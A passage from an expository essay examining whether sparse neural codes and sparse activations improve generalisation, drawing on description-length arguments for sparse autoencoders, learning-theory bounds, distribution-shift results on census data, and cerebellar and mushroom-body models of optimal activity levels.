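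The table also hasn't learned anything that applies to a new image, which matches none of the stored ones. If the k-winners rule activates the closest unit anyway, the table becomes a nearest-neighbour method. This can work well on new cases, but how well depends on how closeness is measured, and the code would be just as sparse with a useless measure.

If each unit in the table has a label, it classifies every training image correctly, even when the labels are random. One unit is active per image whether the labels are real or random, so we can't tell from the activity level whether the system has found a rule or memorised noise.

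### Sharing units

Defenders of sparse codes can fairly reply that an SDR, unlike a lookup table, has a fixed population of units, each belonging to many codes. If a million images each activate 40 of 2,048 units and use them evenly, each unit is active for about 19,500 images. If the system also has to reconstruct the images from its active units, a unit can hardly store one particular image and will tend to represent something thousands of images share.

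This reply works only if activity is sparse, the number of units is limited, and the task rewards sharing them. *Second generation sparse models* (2011), a thesis on sparse coding, treats the sparsity level and the dictionary size as separate settings and notes that theory offered no guidelines for choosing either.

Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, build the reply into the objective. They keep the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty and add a penalty on the greatest strength each dictionary element reaches in any input. This penalty applies once per element, so it is much smaller per use for an element that serves 1,000 inputs equally than for one that serves a single input. They prove that removing an element improves the objective under a condition that is easier to meet when the element's use is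 concentrated in a few inputs. The extreme case is a lookup table, where each unit serves one input.

They tested the method on small greyscale patches of photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset, with 128 elements available. Removing one or both penalties changed the reconstruction error as follows:

| Penalty | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.117 |
| On activity only | 0.112 |
| On use of the dictionary only | 0.108 |
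| Both | 0.099 |

The activity penalty helped a little by itself and much more when combined with the other penalty. Repeated runs varied by 0.006 to 0.009, so the order of the two middle rows is uncertain. In a comparison with less training data, the full method used 19 elements, while two sparse autoencoders used 56 and 61 and had slightly higher errors.

### Sparse autoencoders as compression

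Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey apply description length to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as compression* (2024). They imagine sending a language model's activations to a friend, who has the autoencoder's decoder and needs only the list of active units and their strengths. If k of D units are active and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

k × (B + log2 D) bits.

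For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a typical sparse autoencoder has 65 of 25,000 units active per token (a word or piece of a word). Identifying those units and giving each one's strength with 7 bits takes 1,405 bits. Sending the model's own 768 activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance.

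At the sparse extreme, the paper considers a dictionary with one unit for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one unit is ever active. It gives a description length of 13,993 bits, but it gets this by multiplying the 1,999 bits that name the unit by the 7 bits for its strength. Under the formula they should be added, which gives 2,006 bits. This is still longer than the ordinary autoencoder's message, but only because the dictionary covers every possible sequence. A dictionary with one unit for each token in a dataset of a billion tokens would need fewer than 40 bits per token.

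By this count, the lookup table gives a much shorter description. The paper leaves out the dictionary on the grounds that its fixed size becomes negligible as the data accumulate. This is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 elements, but the table's dictionary grows by 5,376 bits with every new token, so the count can rule out the table only if it includes the dictionary.

In the paper's experiment, Ayonrinde and his co-authors trained autoencoders with different widths and activity levels on handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error on test images. Narrow autoencoders with many active units learned dots and small fragments, while very wide ones with few active units learned features close to whole digits from the dataset. Autoencoders between these extremes gave the shortest description, and their features were pen strokes that many digits share. This fits the defenders'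 reply, but because all the autoencoders had the same test error, the experiment can't show that the shortest description generalises best.

The paper also describes two situations where the code with the fewest active units isn't the shortest. One is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder with units for "red" and "car" adds a third unit for "red car", which replaces the other two when both apply. This always lowers the average number of active units. The other concerns categories within categories. An autoencoder can have separate units for "bird" and "other animal", or a unit for "animal" and a second one for "bird" that the sender mentions only if "animal" is active. The paper's formulas give these lengths for some simple cases:

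| Case | Units | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things and cars each in 10% of inputs, independent | red, car | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| | red only, car only, red car | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| The same, but 90% of red things are cars | red, car | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| | red only, car only, red car | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Animals in half of inputs, half of them birds | bird, other animal | 0.50 | 1.62 |
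| | animal, then bird | 0.75 | 1.50 |

A unit for "red car" shortens the description only when "red" and "car" often occur together. The nested code for animals is always shorter than the separate one, even though it activates more units.

Fel and colleagues extend this analysis to units that switch on in blocks, and they do count the bits needed to describe the dictionary, spread over the inputs. Suppose the 2,048 units form 512 blocks of four, and 10 blocks are active. There are still 40 active units, but naming the blocks takes 68 bits, compared with 280 for naming the units individually. The description length depends on which combinations of units the code allows, and limiting the number of active units is only one way to restrict them.

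For DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks of two to four units gave the shortest descriptions at every dictionary width and activity level tested. In an older vision model, InceptionV1, an ordinary sparse autoencoder used separate units for curves at different angles, while a single block covered all the angles. Describing the angle by the position within a block takes more active numbers than giving each angle its own unit, but it uses fewer units to represent what is really one feature.

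Other recent work leaves the dictionary out of the description length. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures the length of the code by its total activity. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) assume that sender and receiver already share the dictionary, and count only active units. They show that a tight limit on activity can favour units that mix several concepts, especially concepts that often occur together. In their simplified model, whenever the best autoencoder for a given limit mixes concepts, one that keeps them separate needs more active units to reconstruct the data equally well.

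Mixing features in one unit could harm generalisation when the distribution changes. In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, every training picture of a cat or dog has a red top-left pixel. A code with units for "cat with red pixel" and "dog with red pixel" needs one active unit per picture, while a code that represents the animal and the pixel separately needs two. The limit on activity favours the mixed units, which no longer fit when the pixel turns yellow.

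### The rule that reads the code

All these lengths describe inputs, but the generalisation in step 3 of the argument usually concerns a rule that maps inputs to answers, and that rule needs its own description. Suppose each of the 2,048 units votes yes or no on whether a picture shows an animal. Stating all the votes takes 2,048 bits, whether 40 units are active per picture or 1,000. If only 20 units vote, naming them and stating their votes takes about 179 bits. This saving comes from a sparse hypothesis, and learning theorists can use this kind of saving to bound the number of examples a learner needs.

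Sparse coding could still help indirectly if the units it learns correspond to real causes and the answer depends on only a few of them. We can test this by training classifiers on the codes of sparse autoencoders. But pushing activity lower can make the rule longer. With the nested code in the table, a rule for recognising animals needs only the "animal" unit. With the sparser code, it needs both "bird" and "other animal", and if the code splits further into a separate unit for each of 30 kinds of animal, the rule has to list all 30.

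## What learning theory proves about sparsity and generalisation

The shorter a rule's description, the fewer examples it must fit before it will probably be right about new cases too. The simplest theorem showing this has a proof of only a few lines.

### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite class H of rules, one of which is correct, and all examples come independently from the same distribution. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

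m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits the data has an error of at most ε. Up to a constant factor, ln|H| is the number of bits needed to pick out one rule from H, which is why this is called an Occam bound.

As an example, take 1,000 features that are each on or off, and let H contain every rule that depends on five of them. There are about 8.25 × 10^12 ways to choose the features and 2^32 ways to assign answers to their 32 combinations, so H has at most 3.5 × 10^22 rules. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01), the bound is (51.9 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,131 examples. The same formula gives these numbers for other cases:

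| Features available | Features the rule uses | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5, known in advance | 536 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1,131 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 1,822 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15,367 |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 14.5 million |

Not knowing which features matter only modestly increases the number of examples needed. Searching through 1,000 features takes about 600 extra examples, and a million takes about 700 more. Using more features in the rule increases the number much faster, because an arbitrary rule on k features requires learning 2^k answers.

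At this accuracy, the learner needs about 14 more examples for each extra bit of description. For the earlier rule in which units vote on whether a picture shows an animal, it needs about 2,600 examples if 20 units vote and about 28,500 if all 2,048 do.

The proof uses only the number of rules, not their sparsity. Any list of 3.5 × 10^22 rules, however arbitrary, would have the same guarantee if it was fixed before anyone saw the data and contained the correct rule. Sparse rules have an advantage because there are few of them, if the correct rule is among them.

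### Test cases from a different distribution

The Occam bound assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Aaronson and colleagues remove this assumption for sparse hypotheses. They start from a 1989 theorem by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, which replaces ln|H| with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. The theorem also covers infinite classes, such as rules with adjustable thresholds.

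Suppose a class of rules on k features has VC dimension V. If the learner has to find the k features among n, it has at most n^k lists to choose from, and the VC dimension rises to at most 4V + 10k ln n. The number of examples needed therefore grows as (V + k log n)/ε, apart from another logarithmic factor. The k log n term comes from having to search for the relevant features. The theorem has an unspecified constant, so it gives the growth rate but not the number of examples a particular problem needs.

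Suppose the true rule f and the learned rule h each use at most k features. Then the set A of features that either rule uses has at most 2k members. If h fits enough training examples, its error is at most ε on every test distribution where the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training, even if the other features change arbitrarily.

The proof relies on the fact that whether h and f agree on a case depends only on the features in A. If the joint distribution of those features is the same in training and testing, h and f disagree equally often in both. The 1989 theorem limits how often they disagree in training, so the same limit applies in testing.

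A rule can fail on test pictures even if the true rule's features keep their distribution, as the earlier red pixel example shows. Let x₁ be 1 for a dog and x₂ be 1 for a yellow pixel. The true rule is f(x) = x₁, and the rule that swaps the labels when the pixel is yellow is h(x) = x₁ XOR x₂, which outputs 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. If the pixel is yellow in every test picture, h is always wrong, even though x₁ has the same distribution as before.

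A learner that could use only one feature would avoid this mistake, but sparsity doesn't prevent every mistake of this kind. Suppose all the emeralds in the training data came from one mine and all the sapphires from another. A rule that predicts colour from the mine is then as sparse as one that predicts it from the type of gem, and it fits equally well. If both types of gem later come from both mines, the joint distribution of mine and gem type has changed, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the rule based on the mine.

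Aaronson and colleagues also allow the two distributions to agree only approximately. Suppose every event that makes up at least a fraction ε of the test cases is at least r times as common in training as in testing. The number of training examples needed then grows by a factor of roughly 1/r, so it about doubles if r is one half. If the test cases often contain combinations of the relevant features that never occur in training, r is zero and there is no guarantee.

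The result is weaker when no sparse rule is perfect. Even if the relevant features keep their distribution, the bound on test error is then the lowest training error of any rule in the class, plus the lowest sum of training and test error for a single rule, plus ε. If the best rule is wrong on 12% of cases in both training and test, the bound is three times that, or 36%, plus ε.

### The choice of basis

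The number of features a rule uses depends on which features the learner starts with. Suppose the learner in Goodman's puzzle receives the time t and a feature g in place of the gem type e, where g equals e before time T and 1 − e afterwards. The rule that emeralds will turn blue then uses only g, while the rule that they stay green uses both g and t. Goodman made the same point about a culture whose basic colour words switch meaning on a certain date. To deal with this, Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner perceives the world through distinguished features, such as sight and sound.

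Neural networks have a milder version of the problem. Their first layer often applies an arbitrary linear transformation, which can spread one feature across many units. For example, if a layer replaces x₁ and x₂ with their sum and difference, a rule that used only x₁ now needs both new values.

To handle such cases, Aaronson and colleagues define a k-subspace junta as a rule of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows. The rule depends on k weighted sums of the inputs, and rotating the inputs doesn't change k. The theorem about changed distributions also holds for these rules if the inputs have the same distribution in training and testing after projection onto the subspace spanned by the rows of both rules' matrices.

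If g is a square wave, even rules based on one weighted sum have infinite VC dimension, so the paper restricts g to combinations of a fixed number of polynomial thresholds. This class covers classifiers built from ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). The bound on the VC dimension then contains a term of order kn instead of k log n. For 5 weighted sums of 1,000 inputs, kn is 5,000, while k ln n is about 35. The linear growth with n is unavoidable, because a threshold on a single weighted sum already has VC dimension n.

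Subspace juntas also cover only linear changes of basis. Replacing e with g in Goodman's puzzle isn't linear, so the assumption about distinguished features is still needed.

### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues looked for the effect in US census data from 2024. They trained models on data from 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, holding back a fifth of the data for validation, and then tested them on 58,797 Texans. Of the 711 input columns, 287 belong to the standard version of this task, and the rest came from other census tasks and weren't necessarily relevant. The models were logistic regressions with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. A weaker penalty lets the model use more features. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, at six of the 17 penalty strengths:

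| Average number of non-zero features | Penalty relative to the weakest | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500,000 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| 101.6 | 19,000 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 310.8 | 6,700 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 603.6 | 1,000 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| 671.8 | 200 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 701.8 | 1 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

Accuracy on Texans peaks at 0.868 with about 101 features and falls to 0.773 with about 702. Over the same range, accuracy on other Californians barely changes, so someone with only Californian data would have no reason to prefer the sparser model. The models with more than about 100 features also include features whose distributions differ more between the two states.

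The authors call this an association between sparsity and out-of-distribution performance. They compared the distribution of each feature separately, but the theorem concerns the features' joint distribution. They also don't know which features the true rule uses.

The number of features may not be the main cause of the fall. Performance on Texans falls by only 1.4 percentage points when the number of features rises from about 102 to 604. It falls another 8.1 points as the last hundred or so features are added, but over that range the penalty also becomes a thousand times weaker, which allows the weights to grow. Some columns stand for categories that appear only in the Californian data, so they are zero for every Texan. Large weights on columns that behave differently in Texas could explain much of the fall.

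### When the active units change with the input

A rule applied to an SDR with 40 of 2,048 units active at a time may well use all 2,048 units across many inputs. If so, k, the number of units the rule uses, is 2,048 rather than 40, and these theorems show no benefit from the SDR's sparsity.

A layer with very few active units can be as flexible as a lookup table. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of n ReLU units, at most k of which are active for any input that can occur. Even with k = 1, such a network can compute every function of log₂ n on/off inputs. Each hidden unit has a threshold that only one combination of inputs exceeds, and its output weight gives the function's value for that combination. With 2,048 units, the network can compute any function of 11 on/off inputs, so its VC dimension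 is at least 2,048 even though only one unit is active at a time.

Sparse activity can still reduce the number of examples a network needs. Awasthi and colleagues measure the flexibility of a class of networks by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best-fitting network in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on m training inputs, on average. If all n units can be active for every input, and their weights have a fixed maximum size, the complexity is at most of order n/√m. If only k units can be active per input, there are at most km activations across the m inputs. A unit that is active for t inputs can match random labels to a degree proportional to √t, so the total is largest when all units are active equally often. This limits the complexity to order √(nk/m).

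The proof by Awasthi and colleagues has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs to the network. By their bound, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows as knd/ε², compared with at least n²/ε² for networks without the limit on activity. The limit therefore helps only if n is much larger than kd. With 40 of 2,048 units active, the network would need to have far fewer than 51 inputs.

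They conjectured that the extra factor was unnecessary. In September 2026, Li, Sha and colleagues removed it in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, but introduced a logarithmic factor. With 40 of 2,048 units active, √(nk) is about a seventh of n, but the logarithmic factor is about 55 for a million examples, which more than cancels the gain. The same paper proves a lower bound without the logarithmic factor, so a better proof might remove it.

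The lower bound also shows that the total number of units still matters. Its proof divides the n units into n/k groups of k. Each group responds to a different input, and its output can have either sign, so the network can store n/k arbitrary answers, again like a lookup table.

√(nk/m) grows with k, but when the maximum size of the weights is fixed, networks with more active units can have larger outputs, and this alone raises their Rademacher complexity. Li and colleagues therefore also study networks rescaled to remove this difference. For one particular loss function, and for thresholds about as large as the weights allow, they prove that the error above the best achievable is of order √(n/(km)) in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. In this setting, a smaller k makes learning harder. A layer of 2,048 units needs about 40 times as many examples with one unit active as with 40,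 because it can store 2,048 separate answers with one active but only about 51 with 40. This is direct evidence against step 2 of the argument as a general claim, since fewer active units can allow a more complicated function.

Sparse activity does make the whole network small in one setting, where the units have no thresholds and at most k of them can be active for any input in a ball around zero. If an input x is not on any unit's boundary, every unit that is ever active must be active for either x or −x, so there can be at most 2k such units. The other units have no effect, so the network generalises like a small one.

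Awasthi and colleagues also prove a link between sparse activity and simplicity. When each input is either on or off and all combinations are equally likely, flipping one input changes the output of a sparsely active network relatively little on average. An unrestricted network, by contrast, can compute parity (whether an even or odd number of inputs are on), which changes with every flip. Functions that are insensitive to such flips are close to polynomials of limited degree, which a learner can find by regression. So in this setting, keeping few units active does favour simpler functions, because it makes the network's output robust to a kind of noise.

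But the degree in the proof grows with the eighth power of k, and 40^8 is more than 6 trillion, so the theorem is of no practical use for an SDR with k = 40. It also assumes that the inputs are uniformly distributed. If the inputs include products of pairs of variables, a network with only one active unit per input can compute the parity of the original variables. Awasthi and colleagues show that learning such networks on these inputs is computationally hard for a large family of algorithms.

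### Bounds that need a stable active set

A trained network may be much simpler than the worst network in its class. In *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2023) take advantage of this by examining which units are inactive in a particular ReLU network. For a given input, inactive units contribute nothing to the output. If they also stay inactive when all the weights change slightly, those changes affect the output only through the active units. The output is therefore less sensitive to these changes when fewer units are active.

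The paper turns this insensitivity into a generalisation bound using PAC-Bayes theory, which compares a distribution over slightly altered copies of the trained network with a reference distribution chosen without the training data. If the weights can change a lot without affecting the network's answers, they can be described with less precision. Explanations of generalisation in terms of flat minima use the same idea.

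To use the bound, one chooses how many units to count as inactive in each layer. For the bound to hold without a penalty, the total input to each of these units must be far enough below zero on every training example. The bound on test error is the sum of three terms:

- the training error, counting answers that are correct by too small a margin as errors
- a penalty for training examples where the inactive units come too close to becoming active
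- a term for the distance between the trained and reference weights, which grows roughly as √(k/m), where k is the largest number of units in any layer that may be active

The last term replaces the square root of the layer's width with the square root of k. This benefit comes from activation sparsity, and different inputs can use different units. But the inactive units need a safety gap that grows exponentially with depth. Fixing the number of active units doesn't guarantee this gap. In a k-winners layer, the unit ranked k + 1 may fall just short of the cut-off, so a tiny change in the weights could swap it with a winner.

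Muthukumar and Sulam tested their bound on networks with 100 to 1,000 units in a hidden layer, which classified handwritten digits from MNIST. For a network with 100 units, the bound was non-vacuous, meaning that it guaranteed an error below 100%. This required a reference network trained on 5% of the data, because the bound stayed close to 100% with a reference network of all zeros. Wider networks had a smaller share of their weights in the part that could be active, so the bound didn't rise drastically with width. Of the various changes to the weights for which they measured this share, small ones, such as one part in 10,000, showed the strongest effect.

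Sparse coding needs a similar kind of stability when a classifier uses the codes. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, analyse a method that learns a dictionary and a linear predictor together. If a slight change to the dictionary produces a completely different code, the predictor's answer could change, because the code is its input. The different code wouldn't matter if the only aim were to reconstruct images and the reconstruction were equally good.

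Mehta and Gray make two assumptions to prevent this. No set of k dictionary elements can be nearly redundant, and the inactive elements must fall short of becoming active by some margin on every training input. They then prove that the inactive elements stay inactive if the dictionary changes by no more than

margin² × λ / 43,

where λ is the strength of the L1 penalty. The code itself changes by an amount proportional to √k times the change in the dictionary.

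For inputs of dimension d, m training examples and a dictionary of n elements, with n larger than d, the main term of their bound is of order √(nd/m). The number of active elements, k, appears only in a smaller term that shrinks faster as the data grow. With patches of 64 pixels and 128 elements, for example, nd is 8,192 whether each patch activates 5 elements or 50. A separate bound for inputs of very high dimension is of order n√(k/m). Sparser codes lower this bound, but the size of the dictionary affects it more.

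These bounds also require large samples. When n is larger than d, the number of examples must exceed 387/(margin² × λ). The margin can't be larger than λ, so with λ = 0.1 the bound requires at least 387,000 examples. With a margin of 0.01, it requires almost 39 million. In experiments on real data, Mehta and Gray found that the margin could be very small for exactly k active elements but became reasonable if they counted a few inactive elements as active.

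Recent theory for larger architectures is also limited when the active set changes with the input. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) studies attention layers in which each position in a text draws on only a few others. Its bound covers connections and weights that are the same for every input, and the paper states that the result doesn't directly apply to attention that depends on the input. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) analyses networks that send each input to only some of their subnetworks, called experts. Its bound allows for three active experts out of four, but the trained networks used barely more than one on average, so the experiments couldn't test how generalisation depends on the number of active experts.

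### Sparse connections, and how tight the bounds are

Weight sparsity is easier to analyse than activation sparsity because the same weights are zero for every input. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) proves a bound for deep networks that grows with the square root of the number of non-zero weights, multiplied by a factor for depth. The bound doesn't require a limit on activity or a stable set of active units. If only 5% of the weights in a 1,000 by 1,000 layer are non-zero, the count falls from 1,000,000 to 50,000, and the layer's contribution to the bound becomes about 4.5 times smaller.

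Nong and Ledent compare their bound for sparse weights with Muthukumar and Sulam's bound for sparse activations. If the non-zero weights all have the same size and depth is treated as a constant, the activation bound is larger by a factor of about √k, where k is the number of active units. Nong and Ledent also extend their bound to weights that are small but not exactly zero, by counting the large weights and limiting the combined size of the small ones. Neither their bound nor its extension helps for a network with few active units but dense weights.

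No bound discussed here is tight enough to predict how well a practical network will generalise. For the layer with 50,000 non-zero weights, the square root of weights divided by examples would already be 1 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, before any factors for depth. Nong and Ledent trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that their bound was much lower than one that counts all the weights, but they left out logarithmic factors. They also acknowledge that such bounds "remain vacuous at realistic scale" for large, deep networks. The non-vacuous result for activation sparsity is for a network with 100 hidden units on one of the easiest image datasets. Non-vacuous only means that the bound guarantees less than 100% error, which can still be far from the actual error.

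Large networks often generalise well even when every standard bound is vacuous, so a vacuous bound isn't evidence that sparsity fails to help. Similarly, the actual error may not fall with k even if an upper bound on it does. The worst-case results of Li and colleagues are more informative, because they show that a limit on active units can't guarantee simplicity by itself. Such a limit still allows many functions, and whether it helps on real data depends on which one the network learns.

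## Models of neural populations: how many units should be active

Neuroscientists have studied this question in models where they can change a layer's activity level, keep the rest of the network fixed, and measure how well it then learns. Most of these models are based on the cerebellum, which helps control movement. An input layer connects at random to a much larger layer, where a threshold leaves only the most strongly driven units active. A read-out unit then learns to produce the right answer from those units. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* that in a cat, about 7,000 inputs feed the roughly 200,000 cells that connect to one read-out neuron. Because only the read-out learns, what it learns about one input affects its response to another only to the extent that both inputs activate the same units in the large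 layer.

### Separating inputs also separates their variants

Lowering the activity level helps a model discriminate between similar inputs by giving them different codes, which the read-out can then treat differently. But it makes generalisation harder, because most of these models generalise by giving variants of one input similar codes, so that the read-out treats them alike.

To see why, suppose each unit in the large layer adds up its inputs with random weights, and the units with the highest totals become active. Take two photographs of the same dog, whose input patterns have a correlation of 0.9. A dog and a cat have a correlation of 0.5, and a dog and a truck have none. If u and v are a unit's totals for two pictures, and a fraction a of all totals exceed the threshold h, the share of active units that the two codes have in common is

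P(u > h and v > h) / a.

If the totals follow a normal distribution, this gives:

| Activity level | Same dog, two photographs | Dog and cat | Dog and truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% | 44% | 20% |
| 10% | 69% | 32% | 10% |
| 2% | 58% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 54% | 13% | 1% |

At an activity level of 1%, the dog and the truck share almost no active units, which makes them easier to tell apart. But the two photographs of the dog now share only about half their active units, and the dog and the cat share very few.

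Kang and Toyoizumi (2024), in *Distinguishing examples while building concepts in hippocampal and artificial networks*, derive a formula for the correlation between two codes in networks of on/off units. This correlation depends only on the activity levels of the two layers and the correlation between the inputs, so adding units or connections doesn't restore the lost overlap.

The counting arguments left this problem open because they cover only noise that acts on the code itself. Suppose random connections produce a code with 40 of 2,048 units active from inputs of which half are on, and a match requires at least 20 shared active units. If noise flips 5% of the inputs, the new code shares about 23 active units with the original on average and usually still matches. If noise flips 10% of the inputs, the average overlap falls to about 17 and the match usually fails. By contrast, losing 10%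 of the code's own active units would leave 36, well above the threshold.

### Random connections and random categories

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) analysed this trade-off in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*. Their units receive random connections from two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context. A unit with mixed selectivity responds to particular combinations of the two. Such units let a linear read-out learn rules like XOR, which it can't learn from the two sources alone.

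The read-out in their model has to sort combinations into two classes, and then correctly classify noisy versions of them. The error is lowest at an intermediate activity level, which was close to 10% in all the realistic cases they analysed. At higher levels, the codes for different combinations overlap too much, and at much lower levels, noise changes too large a share of the active units.

*Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014) studies inputs that come in clusters. Each cluster stands for one stimulus, such as a smell, and its members are noisy versions of a central pattern. The read-out has to learn which clusters belong to which class, for example which smells mean food and which mean danger.

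They find that random connections amplify noise, and amplify it more when the code is sparser. Sompolinsky gives an example in *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks*, a lecture on this work. He measures noise on a scale where 0 means that a variant is identical to the original and 1 means that it is no closer than a random pattern. Noise of 0.2 in the input becomes about 0.6 in the large layer. For this input, the formula behind the table gives about 0.6 when about 2% of the units are active, and only about 0.41 when half are.

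Lower activity also helps by reducing excess overlap between clusters. If 100 inputs drive 1,000 units, the codes keep traces of the 100 original dimensions, so some pairs of clusters overlap more than they would by chance. Together, the two effects produce a best activity level, but Sompolinsky gives no number for it. He reports that the error is high for very sparse codes and rises only gradually as codes become denser than the best level. If so, having somewhat too many active units is safer than having far too few.

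He also shows that when the input is noisy, making the large layer even larger reduces the error only until it levels off above zero, which he found surprising. Without noise, the error keeps falling. In the counting arguments, by contrast, longer codes make errors vanishingly rare.

The sparsest possible code has drawbacks even when the input has no noise. The review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers a hypothetical fruit fly that uses one neuron per smell. With about 2,000 neurons in the relevant layer, the fly could encode only about 2,000 smells, and it would miss a smell whenever the neuron for that smell failed to respond.

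Recent theory also supports sparse codes for telling stimuli apart. *Dynamics of sensory stimulus representations in recurrent neural networks and in mice* (2025) analyses how well a linear read-out can separate two classes of stimuli as activity in a recurrent network evolves. In that model, the network retains information about the stimulus in the long run only if the code is sparse.

These results concern separating stimuli and recognising noisy versions of known ones. If the classes are arbitrary, knowing that one smell means food doesn't help classify a new smell, so the read-out has no general rule to learn. A best activity level near 10% therefore supports step 1 of the argument, about noise, rather than step 3, about new cases. It is also at least five times the level Numenta typically uses.

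### Connections that fit the clusters

The limit on sparsity in Babadi and Sompolinsky's model comes from the random connections. When the connections encode the clusters instead, very sparse codes reduce both the noise within clusters and the excess overlap between them, so the read-out makes fewer errors.

Suppose a unit receives 100 inputs with values of +1 or −1, and its weights equal the central pattern of one cluster. For members of the cluster with about 10 inputs flipped, the weighted sum averages about 80, with a standard deviation of 6. For unrelated patterns, it averages about 0, with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 50 is five standard deviations from both averages, so the unit responds to almost every member of its cluster and almost nothing else. With a few such units for each cluster, the code hardly changes from one member to the next, even if very few units are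 active.

So the same activity level can be harmful with random connections and very effective with suitable ones. The suitable connections reflect prior knowledge of the clusters, so they help with a new version of a familiar smell, but there is no reason to expect them to help with a smell from a cluster the system has never encountered.

### When nearby inputs have similar answers

In many real tasks, similar inputs have similar answers. If you push your arm slightly harder, your hand ends up slightly further away. Xie and colleagues use the same network to compare these tasks with the random categories of earlier models. Its large layer consists of ReLU units, and its read-out weights are fitted by least squares, which minimises the squared error on the training examples.

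In the random-category task, the network had to learn labels for 1,000 random 50-dimensional patterns and then classify slightly noisy copies of them. The best activity level was below 10% regardless of the number of patterns, their dimension or the amount of noise, which agrees with the earlier work.

In the second kind of task, the network had to learn a continuous function of three variables from 30 examples and was then tested on new points from anywhere in the same space. Each function has a length scale γ, which is large if the output changes slowly with the input. The best activity level was much higher for slowly varying functions than for quickly varying ones, and the difference was greatest when training examples were scarce.

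The explanation again involves overlap. After training, the network's answer for a new input is a weighted combination of what it learned from the training examples, and each example's influence depends on how much its code overlaps with the new one. Xie and colleagues call this overlap the kernel:

K(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′) / M,

where h(x) is the activity of the M units for input x. If a new input's code overlaps with none of the training codes, the network outputs zero, however simple the function it should have learned.

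Ideally, the overlap between the codes for two inputs should fall with distance at the same rate as the correlation between their right answers. In these tasks, that correlation is exp(−d²/2γ²) for inputs at distance d. With γ = 1, it is 0.90, 0.61 and 0.37 for pairs of inputs with correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0. In the table above, the overlaps at an activity level of 50% are similar (86%, 67% and 50%), while those at 2% are much too low (58%, 17% and 2%). With γ = 0.3, the correlations between answers fall to 0.33, 0.004 and almost zero, and the overlaps at 2% are closer.

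Xie and colleagues express the same point in terms of frequencies. Any function on their input space is a sum of slow and fast waves. If c is the amount of a particular wave in the target function and λ measures how strongly the network's kernel represents that wave, the expected error on new inputs is

C₁ × Σ (c / (C₂ + λ))², summed over all the waves,

where C₁ and C₂ are the same for every wave. A larger λ reduces the error from that wave. Raising the activity level increases λ for slow waves relative to fast ones, so denser codes favour slowly varying functions and sparser codes favour quickly varying ones. Random categories depend mostly on the fast waves, which is why sparse codes do best on them.

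This is a serious problem for step 2 of the argument. If a simple function is one that varies slowly, then lowering the activity level in this model weakens the preference for simple functions. This does the most harm when there are few training examples, which is when a learner most needs that preference. Li and colleagues' worst-case bounds gave similar evidence, since under those bounds layers with fewer active units could store more arbitrary answers. Xie and colleagues' result is about average performance on specific tasks, so it is closer to how a real system might perform.

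In this model, an activity level of 90% also performs about as well as one of 10%, because most of the λ values are the same for both. Learning therefore depends on how far the activity level is from 50%, in either direction, which is hard to reconcile with a simplicity argument based on the number of active units. Xie and colleagues consider only levels below 50% because denser activity is rare in the brain and probably uses more energy.

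They also modelled four specific tasks:

| Task | Kind of answer | Best activity level |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting where a two-joint arm will be 0.2 seconds later | Smooth | Much higher than for random categories |
| Sorting smells into good and bad, as in fruit flies | Arbitrary categories | Below 10% |
| Cancelling the electrical signals that a fish itself produces | Smooth | Improvement levels off at a fairly high level |
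| Adjusting eye movements to head movements | Straight lines with a sharp bend | Good over a wide range, including sparse codes |

The last task shows that a low activity level isn't always a disadvantage for a structured function. That task's function depends only on head velocity, and its sharp bend includes some high-frequency components.

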